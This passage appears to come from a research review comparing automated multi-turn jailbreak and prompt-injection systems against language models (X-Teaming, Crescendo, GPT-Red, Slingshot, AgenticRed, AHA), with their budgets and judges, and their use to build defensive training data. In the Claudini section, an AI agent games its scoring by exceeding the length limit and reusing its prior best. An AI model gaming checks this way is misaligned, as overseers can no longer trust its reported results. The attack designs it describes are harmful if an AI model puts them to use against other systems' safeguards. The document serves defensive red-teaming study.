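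MT-JailBench's version of X-Teaming's retry rule also works poorly with a small budget. A stalled turn can use four messages, so two stalled turns can use eight of the ten allowed.

The generous budget is instead unfair to Crescendo. X-Teaming could start up to ten new conversations, while Crescendo had one and could use the extra messages only to retry refused turns more often, so its results stayed flat. In Crescendo's original study, ten separate runs reached far more goals than one, so ten new starts might have improved its results here too.

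When each attack had one start and 10 messages, Crescendo led on three of the four targets and X-Teaming led on GPT-5. With 20 messages, X-Teaming also led on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so the ranking can depend on the message limit. Crescendo's results vary by four or five points even between budgets that should hardly affect it, so leads of that size may be chance.

### How far the judges disagree

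Each attack in MT-JailBench stops when its judge reports a success. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker share the five-point judge, while Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each use a yes-or-no judge adapted from the attack's original paper. To check the reported successes, Zhang and colleagues had all three judges score the same replies and counted a success only when all three agreed.

With the generous budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and Chain of Attack's fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. Across the four targets, Crescendo's success rate fell by 5 to 9 points and X-Teaming's by 11 to 19. Chain of Attack's judge accepted fewer than half of the successes that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge had reported. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack can overfit to it and inflate its results.

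These figures may understate the success of the two attacks with lenient judges. An attack that stops at a weak reply has no chance to improve it, so Foot-in-the-Door might have succeeded under the other judges if it had continued. The comparison between Crescendo and X-Teaming is fairer because both stop by the same criterion.

The next table combines the two controls, the tight budget and unanimous judges.

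| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

With equal budgets, Crescendo leads on three targets and X-Teaming on GPT-5, by margins of 7 to 12 goals out of 159. With the generous budget and the same unanimous judges, X-Teaming led on all four, by 7 to 19 points. X-Teaming therefore keeps its advantage under a stricter definition of success but loses it on three targets when its search is limited.

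A unanimous verdict can still be wrong, because all three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions and may share mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also uses the same model for all its judges, so that differences between them reflect their methods. It reports false successes separately from missed ones because false successes directly inflate the ASR. Requiring unanimity reduces false successes but misses more real ones. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), no way of combining judges, including a majority vote, clearly agrees best with human judgment.

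The same problem affects attacks that don't involve a team. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. The table averages four of the attacks over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
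| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step had picked for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier rejected all the fictional scenarios, so it isn't simply more lenient than the language model.

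A judge can create a false difference between two sets of replies even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two targets. Their judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it tends to miss successes against one target and to count failures as successes against the other. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, a larger gap than any between Crescendo and X-Teaming in the combined test. A judge can create the same kind of false difference between two attacks on one target.

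### Which modules account for the success

To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its modules one at a time with those of the other attacks. They kept the best version after each stage. They targeted only GPT-4o, with a limit of 20 messages.

Prompt generation made the largest difference. Success was highest with Crescendo's own generator and fell substantially with any other. Better refinement and flow control brought moderate gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming did well because they write each message in response to the target instead of following a script.

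Even the simplest automated attack has a model that writes messages. The roles that distinguish a team, such as X-Teaming's optimizer, correspond to modules that mattered less than the message writer, which weakens the claim that teams owe their success to specialized roles.

One limit of the test is that the researchers simplified most of the other attacks to make the modules interchangeable, but left Crescendo's modules unchanged. X-Teaming's generator, for instance, could use only its first strategy. Crescendo's generator also comes with worked examples, and Feffer and colleagues found that examples in the instructions make PAIR more successful, so part of the apparent advantage of Crescendo's way of writing messages may come from better instructions.

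A separate experiment examined the strategy pool. Rahman and colleagues had found that 40 plans beat ten, but they had not compared them with 40 runs of the same plan. Zhang and colleagues gave X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to both the X-Teaming and Crescendo generators, then ran each up to 15 times per goal, stopping once the goal was achieved. X-Teaming's generator received a new strategy for every run, while Crescendo's reused a single strategy and relied on a high temperature to vary the runs.

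Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's generator took more runs to reach about the same level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling from a fixed strategy can work about as well as an explicit pool of strategies.

They also measured how similar the messages for one goal were across runs, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Against GPT-4o, the opening messages averaged 0.811 for Crescendo and 0.772 for X-Teaming, so the strategy pool produced somewhat more varied openings. Over all turns, the averages were 0.815 and 0.809. On Llama 3 70B, the difference over all turns was almost zero. Conversations that start from different personas seem to become more alike as they approach the goal.

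But the two systems in the experiment differ in their generators as well as their sources of variety. X-Teaming's generator was weaker in a single run and later caught up, as we would expect if new strategies worked on goals that the first had missed. Running that generator 15 times with one strategy would show whether the pool of strategies was responsible. Still, the result shows that a team can't justify its planner merely by the number of strategies it produces.

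There is better evidence for refinement and flow control. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. Its average success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than Crescendo's, with the same generator and the same limit of 20 messages. These components are therefore useful outside X-Teaming. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since X-Teaming's flow control retries more often than Crescendo's and so uses more of the permitted messages.

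### Are multi-turn attacks just repeated sampling?

Repeated sampling may largely explain the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks, according to Novikova and colleagues' summary of *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Each turn, retry and restart gives the attack another chance to succeed, so an attack with many of them will look stronger even if its plans and memory contribute nothing.

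Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack can easily look better just because it gets more attempts. In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, an attack that only varied the target's sampling settings scored 89%, while GCG scored 31%. But the sampling attack could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, whereas GCG had one. With a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

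They then collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. A single reply succeeded roughly 20% of the time under nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but moved others from almost no chance to a small one. Many repetitions turn a small chance into a probable success, which helps explain how merely repeating 160 requests could reach an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

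Multi-turn attacks also contain unnecessary turns. In Wei and colleagues' replay tests, X-Teaming's successful two-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B needed an average of 73% of their messages. A two-turn attack needs either half its messages or all of them, so about 54% of these attacks were single-message jailbreaks that took two turns to find but worked with the last message alone.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from finished conversations and had the target answer the last message again. In conversations that had succeeded, the new answer was still harmful in 52.9% of tests. Some of the other 47.1% may be due to chance, because a target can refuse on a second try what it answered on the first. In conversations that had failed, the new answer was harmful in only 5.9% of tests. If every failed conversation had that chance on each further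 try, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 46% of the time (1 − 0.941¹⁰ ≈ 0.46).

*ADVERSA* (2026) also found that the conversation often mattered little. Four of its 15 conversations produced a jailbreak. Three of those came in the first round, so later turns played no part in them, but four jailbreaks are too few to generalize from.

R³'s ablation provides the main reply to the resampling argument. With the same retry limit, the attacker did better when it learned why earlier turns had failed. Novikova and colleagues describe the system as a limited form of rejection sampling with memory. They leave a comparison with an equal number of single-message attempts to future work, so their result shows that memory improves repeated sampling but doesn't establish that a conversation works better than repeated sampling.

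The baseline results also suggest that repeating a weak attack does little for difficult goals. GOAT with the large attacker succeeded on 10.0% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o in one run and 15.6% in five. If every goal had been equally hard, five independent runs would have reached 41%, but the additional runs mostly succeeded on the same few goals.

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often at ASR@1 than single adversarial prompts for the same kinds of goals. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation uses six messages, so under the resampling argument, a fair comparison would try the single prompt six times.

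He and colleagues come closer to the necessary test by comparing single-message and multi-turn attacks that send roughly equal numbers of messages to the target, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table shows the success rates on HarmBench goals.

| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single messages | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single messages with a strategy library | 71% | 47% | 4% |
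| Crescendo | Conversation | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation planned in advance | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation run by a team | 47% | 38% | 36% |

On Qwen and Llama, the best attack sent single messages, which fits the view that conversations add little. But on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, single messages almost always failed, while X-Teaming and ActorAttack succeeded about ten times as often. Extra chances alone can't easily explain that gap, and neither can having several turns, since Crescendo is also multi-turn and had a success rate of only 11%.

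The reason may be how the targets behave after an early refusal. While training their own attacker, He and colleagues found that it could recover after Qwen refused in the first two turns, but rarely after gpt-oss-20b did. An attack that plans a cautious opening has an advantage against a target like gpt-oss-20b. A team of agents has no clear advantage, since ActorAttack did slightly better than X-Teaming without X-Teaming's optimizer.

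AutoDAN-Turbo's results are just as uneven. It beat PAIR by 36 points on Qwen and 11 on Llama, but by only one goal on gpt-oss-20b. A strategy library can therefore help a lot on one target and hardly at all on another, even before counting the thousands of messages AutoDAN-Turbo normally needs to build one.

### Results on newer models

Crescendo and X-Teaming can also be compared more broadly on the 21 targets where Zhang and colleagues tested the recombined attack. Each attack had one strategy, no restarts and at most 20 messages. Crescendo did better on 13 targets and X-Teaming on eight, with average success rates of 55.5% and 50.7%.

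| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% |

The two Claude models were also the only ones on which Crescendo beat the recombined attack, so X-Teaming's refinement and flow control seem to have made the attack somewhat less effective there. The reason isn't clear from the table. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models can reflect filters and other safeguards around the model, and one attack may trigger these more often than another. X-Teaming could also search far less than in its original study, where it used 50 plans per goal against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

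In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published results on newer targets, with Qwen2.5-32B again writing the messages and GPT-4o judging. In five turns, X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of 159 goals against GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. ActorBreaker scored 8.2%, 11.3% and 26.4% against the same three models. On the older Llama 3.3 70B, X-Teaming reached 80.5% under the same conditions.

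X-Teaming's lead over ActorBreaker therefore persists on these models, but the study didn't include Crescendo or PAIR, so it can't show whether a team still beats a single attacker. The budget still matters a lot. Five more turns raised X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8% to 22.0%, and to 33.9% when the attack resumed from a shortened version of its best conversation.

Tan and colleagues' ten-query test did include single attackers. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB succeeded on only four more goals per 100 than TAP, while AutoDAN-Turbo, despite its strategy library, did much worse than TAP. Neither this test nor Wei and colleagues' covered the most capable models of late 2026.

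## Single trained attackers and automatically designed attack systems

Crescendo, which uses a single attacker, often matched X-Teaming when both could send only a few messages. There are also two newer alternatives to hand-designed teams. One is a single model that is capable enough, or has had enough training, to plan, write and revise attacks by itself. The other is software that designs the attack system, so nobody has to choose its roles in advance.

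### A reasoning model working alone

A reasoning model works through a problem in written notes before it answers. The target doesn't see these notes, so the model can use them to plan an attack without a separate planner. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four such models as attackers against nine targets. Each attacker received one set of instructions, including the goal, and then held a ten-turn conversation with the target. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meant for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

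The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of 70 goals. A goal counts as achieved if any of the 4 attackers got the maximum score from any of the 9 targets at any of the 10 turns, so each goal had 360 chances. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B achieved 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 was jailbroken by at least one attacker on 90% of the goals, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

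To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way. Only 4 of the 900 replies from its targets (0.4%) received the maximum score. In the main experiment, between 2.3% and 7.9% of replies did, depending on the subject, which is a fairer comparison than the 97.14%. Reasoning models still did much better on average, but Qwen3 235B did worse than DeepSeek-V3. It often told the target what it was planning, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A team of agents that keeps its plan in a separate role is less likely to reveal it to the target.

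The attackers also depended on human guidance. Their instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals, and the attackers mostly used the suggested strategies. When told only briefly to jailbreak the target, the attacker appeared unable to succeed. Hagendorff and colleagues used a well-written prompt instead of a team structure, and did not compare the results with a team's.

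### How GPT-Red learns by attacking

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained instead of relying on instructions. The model specializes in planting prompt injections in what an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on the content jailbreaks that X-Teaming and PAIR attempt, so its results may not carry over to those attacks.

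The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. GPT-Red learns through *self-play*, in which the attacker and a group of defenders train against each other:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a harmful objective, such as leaking private data.
2. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender through a query tool. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, with feedback from judge models.
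3. The attacker submits its final version. Automated checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing material that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender works on its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The query tool lets one model do the jobs that X-Teaming divides between an attacker and an optimizer. Wallace and colleagues tested the tool's value separately from the effect of training, using an attacker they had not trained for the purpose. They compared N independent attempts against the defender with N sequential queries, where the attacker could learn from each result. The sequential queries succeeded more often, and the gap grew with N.

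This is good evidence that retries do more than give an attack extra chances. It also shows that an attacker can learn from failure without a team, since this one's only memory was its own working session. However, the tool can return the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words, which an attacker with black-box access would not have.

Training against a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on one narrow class of attack. When trained against many defenders with different weaknesses, the attacker learned to probe each one. In a test with nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others. X-Teaming gets its variety from a planner that must avoid repeating itself, whereas GPT-Red gets it from training against a range of defenders.

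Wallace and colleagues then compared attackers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 without the query tool did about as well as the human competitors. The tool improved its results, and GPT-Red, which was trained from GPT-5.5, did better still, so both the tool and the training seem to help. The study did not test a team of attackers. Few organizations could repeat the training, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

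### Slingshot and the value of a long plan

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) describes a much smaller project that trained an attacker, Slingshot, for a related task. Slingshot is built from the open model Qwen2.5 7B and has no tools. It must persuade an agent that has tools to take a forbidden action, such as sending out private records. The software checks whether the agent took the action. Training took 156 GPU-hours.

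Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts at 41 new tasks against Qwen2.5 32B, the model it was trained to attack. Before training, the same attacker model with adversarial instructions succeeded in 1.7%. The improvement is very large, although the starting point is low partly because Nellessen and Kachman kept only tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time.

Slingshot learned to send short messages of about 70 tokens that read like commands, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate social persuasion. A version limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, and a version with up to three turns reached 77.4%. Long plans evidently weren't necessary against this target, but the experiment can't show that they would have been useless, because three turns leave little room for one.

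The learned style worked well on some other targets and failed on the rest.

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, adversarial instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

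On Gemini, plain instructions succeeded 40.7% of the time, so training accounts for only about 15 points of Slingshot's result. On GPT-5 Nano, training made the attacker worse, and the target refused 99% of attempts. A planner could try something different after such refusals, but Slingshot had learned a single approach from training against one model. GPT-Red's training against many defenders addresses this problem but takes far more resources.

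### Searching over whole systems with AgenticRed

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, leave the attacker's weights alone and search for a better system around it. A designer model, GPT-5, writes complete attack systems as computer programs. The search imitates evolution:

1. It starts from an archive of two systems that people designed, with their success rates.
2. The designer reads the archive and writes three new systems.
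3. Each system attacks 16 goals. The designer corrects any program errors that come up.
4. The best of the three attacks 50 goals and joins the archive with its score.
5. The process repeats for ten generations. Prompts that failed or succeeded go into a memory that later systems can consult.

The systems attack with single messages. Yuan and colleagues evolved them against small open models and then used them unchanged on commercial models. The table compares them with published results for X-Teaming and PAIR on HarmBench.

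| Target | AgenticRed | X-Teaming | PAIR | Messages per AgenticRed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 95.5% | 72.5% | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 75.5% | 38.5% | 221 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 99.0% | 93.0% | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max | 96% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 167 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 957 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 47.5% | 13.0% | 736 |

The automatically designed system performs about as well as the hand-designed team, except that it leads clearly on GPT-5.2 and trails by a smaller margin on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yuan and colleagues took the other methods' figures from another study, so the budgets may differ, and budget strongly affects the results. X-Teaming scored 47.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 in this table but less than 1% under MT-JailBench's tight limits.

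A second evolved system averaged 49 messages per success across seven commercial models, compared with 324 for the system in the table, but it succeeded on 70% of goals instead of 85%.

The search cost between $500 and $1,000, mostly for renting GPUs. Its results depended heavily on the starting archive. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two systems in it, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The search also performed poorly with DeepSeek-R1 as the designer. In an earlier trial, they used an archive of general-purpose designs that received no feedback from the target, including a debate between models and a system that assigns roles. Those two designs scored 0% against Llama 2 7B, and none of the others scored above 6%. Dividing the work into roles evidently does little for an attack that receives no feedback from the target.

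AgenticRed, which uses a model instead of a person to design attack systems, also kept the division of labor. One of the programs it produced makes separate model calls to write prompts, criticize them and revise the approach, a structure familiar from human-designed systems.

### Teams that write programs or test explanations

Two other studies keep a hand-designed team but change what it produces. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, a team that mainly produces code. One agent proposes an approach, a second writes a program that turns a request into an attack, and a third chooses a program and conducts the conversation. After a failure, a coordinator decides which agent should act next. If the program is at fault, the second agent rewrites it.

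With at most 180 messages per goal, EvoSynth averaged 95.9% across seven targets and X-Teaming 85.7%. Most of the difference comes from three models. EvoSynth led by 33 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 15 on each of two Llama models, but by 6 points or less on the other four.

The baseline results call for some caution. Chen and colleagues report 52.5% for X-Teaming and 0.0% for Crescendo on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Crescendo was well ahead in MT-JailBench, which used different budgets and judges.

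Chen and colleagues also replaced each role with a simpler substitute. Success fell by 27.8 points when they replaced the program writer, 11.3 for the coordinator, 6.3 for the role that runs the attack and 4.8 for the role that proposes approaches, which is the closest to X-Teaming's planner. Writing and revising the attack method therefore contributed much more to success than proposing a strategy for it.

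*AGENT HACKS AGENTS* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, a system that attacks coding agents and other agents with tools. A lead model directs four helpers, and the team must state why an attack should work before writing it. AHA records each explanation as a "concept", along with the condition that makes the attack possible and the evidence that would prove the explanation wrong. It reuses a concept only after at least three confirmations, including a successful attack.

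Suppose the concept is that strategy A works when the agent does not check who authorized a change. If a later attack fails because the agent did check, the condition was not met. If the attack fails even though the agent did not check, the explanation is probably wrong. A library of only successful prompts cannot be used to tell these two cases apart.

Mao and colleagues froze the concepts and allowed one attack on each new task. AHA succeeded on 47.0% of tasks on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other systems, which included AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library. The attacks published with the benchmarks are a stronger baseline, although they require no search. They averaged 37.0% by the same method, which reduces AHA's lead from 14 points to 10.

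Part of AHA's lead also came from a stronger model. AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for its research, while most of the other systems used Qwen 3.7 Max. With Qwen, AHA tied for first on one of three benchmarks, led by about one point on another and led by 11 points on the third.

The ablations support the emphasis on explanations. Removing the evidence that would refute a concept lowered success by 13.4 points on average. In one setting, removing the critic, which audits the concepts every ten rounds, barely changed the success rate during the search but cut success on new tasks by 17.8 points. A system's success rate during the search may therefore not reflect how much reusable knowledge it has gained.

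### When an automated researcher loses its library

AgenticRed's trouble with a weaker archive suggests that automatic designers build on existing methods more than they invent new ones. *Claudini* (2026) tested this more directly by having coding agents write new attack algorithms of the GCG type, which search for a string of tokens that forces a particular output. These algorithms need the target's weights, so this is white-box work. The agent writes the search program rather than the attack itself.

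The agent normally starts with 33 published methods and their results. In the ablation it started with only GCG, although it could still use the internet. The table gives the best loss each agent reached. A lower loss means the algorithm came closer to forcing the chosen output.

| Agent | All 33 methods | GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse without the library, and neither beat the best existing method, which reached 1.70 after automatic tuning. Both had beaten it with the library. Opus's result without the library came partly from another published method it found online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

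One algorithm that Opus developed with the library, using unrelated models, succeeded in 100% of tests against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. The agents made most of their progress by combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and they rarely had new ideas. The library holds algorithms for a white-box search, so the size of its effect is little evidence of how much a library of conversational strategies would help. But the result shows that even a very capable model can depend on a written record of earlier work.

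The same study found that agents may improve the score without improving the attack. After Claude ran out of real improvements, it began exceeding the permitted length and starting from its previous best answer. The recorded loss fell, but results on new targets did not improve. A fixed, hand-designed team has fewer opportunities to change the test like this.

### Costs, variety and records

| System | Preparation | Cost of use | Trains the attacker? | What it leaves for a tester to read |
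|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | None | Up to 310 messages per goal | No | Plans and conversations |
| GPT-Red | Similar to training for a production model | Depends on the query limit | Yes | Attacks and test results |
| Slingshot | 156 GPU-hours | 1.3 attempts on average, on tasks it solved | Yes | Short messages |
| AgenticRed | $500–1,000 | 49 or 324 messages per success | No | Programs |
| EvoSynth | None | Up to 180 messages per goal | No | Programs |
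| AHA | 28–100 attempts per setting | One attempt per task | No | Explanations with evidence |

Slingshot and AHA do most of their work in advance, so they suit developers who repeatedly test similar targets. A multi-agent team such as X-Teaming needs no preparation and may take less computation overall for a single evaluation, even if it sends hundreds of messages per goal.

Automated methods do not always produce varied attacks. Slingshot converged on one style, and AgenticRed's designs became repetitive. In one run, two techniques appeared in all ten generations and a third in eight. Yuan and colleagues later rewarded systems for successful prompts that differed from earlier successes, so the systems kept producing new kinds of prompts. EvoSynth's prompts had a median diversity score of about 0.82, compared with 0.63 for X-Teaming's. Some of that difference may be superficial, because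 EvoSynth's programs can scramble or encode text.

AHA describes the variety of its attacks more usefully, grouping its 117 concepts into eight families by why the attack works. One family appeared in 15 of 18 settings and another in only two, so a developer can see which weaknesses are common and which are specific to one agent. With the other systems, testers have to do more of that interpretation themselves. One of AgenticRed's programs is nearly 400 lines long, and what GPT-Red has learned is stored in its weights, although people can read the attacks it writes.

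### Whether training can replace the team's memory

The case for training is that a single model can learn to plan, diagnose and revise. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten new data-theft tasks. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Both models used the same surrounding software, so the difference must come from training. If further training brings similar gains on content jailbreaks, separate planners and optimizers may become unnecessary.

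That software also let the attacker carry lessons from one attempt to the next and choose which task to try, so even the attacker with the most training used external memory and a form of strategy selection. Wallace and colleagues did not test this attacker without these features, so their results do not show whether the features helped. AHA's "memory" ablation is also inconclusive. It lowered success by about four points on average, but it removed the requirement for repeated confirmation, and the system still stored its concepts.

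Written memory seems likely to outlast fixed roles because training stores what worked against past defenders, while a weakness discovered today has to be recorded somewhere until the next training run. Slingshot had nowhere to record that GPT-5 Nano refused its usual approach, so it kept using that approach. A short note kept between attempts might have been enough to make it try something else, without a planner or any other new role.

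## How defenders use these frameworks and defend against them

A record of successful attacks helps the target model's developer as well as the attacker. Each recorded conversation shows where the model should have refused, so the developer can use it to train the next version.

### Turning attacks into training data

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build a training set, XGuard-Train, of 30,695 conversations:

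1. They sampled 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories from an existing collection.
2. X-Teaming's planner wrote two to five plans for each request, and the team carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.
3. When an attack succeeded, a language model replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that explained the problem and fitted the conversation.

The conversations average 5.1 turns, so training on them gives a model examples of refusing after several harmless-looking exchanges. The three targets also took few plans to attack, averaging between 1.3 and 2.2 per success in the HarmBench tests, compared with 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

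To test the data, Rahman and colleagues trained two small open models in three ways: on general instruction data alone, with SafeMTData (the smaller dataset from the ActorAttack project) added, and with about 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations added. The table shows attack success rates under X-Teaming's standard settings.

| Model | Training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General data only | 80.5% | 44.0% |
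| Llama 3.1 8B | With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General data only | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a 28.3% improvement in multi-turn resistance over SafeMTData, is relative and applies to Llama. The average success rate of the two attacks was 29.0% after training on SafeMTData and 20.8% after training on XGuard-Train, a difference of about 8 points. With X-Teaming's full settings, which allow 50 plans per goal, the averages were 51.3% and 35.6%, respectively. Under those settings, X-Teaming alone still succeeded on 52.2% of goals against the model trained on XGuard-Train.

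Each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that produced it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData prepares a model too narrowly for ActorAttack, but XGuard-Train has the same advantage against X-Teaming. Testing each dataset against the other project's attack is fairer. XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success by 57% on Llama and 15% on Qwen, while SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's by 39% on Llama and 2% on Qwen. XGuard-Train seems to generalize better, though on Qwen it lowered ActorAttack's success rate by only about three percentage points.

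The training had little effect on most tests of general ability. Llama's scores on general knowledge and mathematics did not change, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 0.24 to 0.28, and its coding score fell from 0.40 to 0.36. Qwen's scores fell more, from 0.70 to 0.63 on school mathematics and from 0.63 to 0.58 on coding, although SafeMTData reduced its mathematics score much further, to 0.33.

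Training on XGuard-Train did not always improve resistance to single-message attacks. On one collection of 13 such attacks, Llama gave harmful replies 18.0% of the time after this training, compared with 10.0% for both alternatives. Qwen's rate fell from 8.75% to 5.5%.

### When a larger collection gives a weaker defense

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on more successful attacks always makes a model safer. It studied agents that use tools, with prompt injections instead of content jailbreaks. It used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each a single model trained with reinforcement learning.

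Each attacker targeted small open models on 560 practice tasks, and He et al. kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and produced 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained agents on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent copies recorded examples of good behavior. They tested the agents on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training, including TAP.

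The table shows each agent's success rate under whichever of the three attacks worked best. The last column is for a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which the researchers designed to find more varied attacks.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE-Red's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
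| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons with RL-Hammer's. Only one gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the others are one or two tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the results overstate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks. The experiment compares two trained agents, so it does not show that training made either one easier to hijack.

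The probable cause is repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing it on every task than by looking for another. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but those incentives measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. X-Teaming's diversity scores are also based on text similarity, so they don't rule out the same problem in XGuard-Train.

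PIPETTE-Red measures variety by how an attack works. A language model describes the method behind each successful injection, leaving out details of the task, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into 32 basic strategies. For each new attack, another model judges how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker then receives an extra reward:

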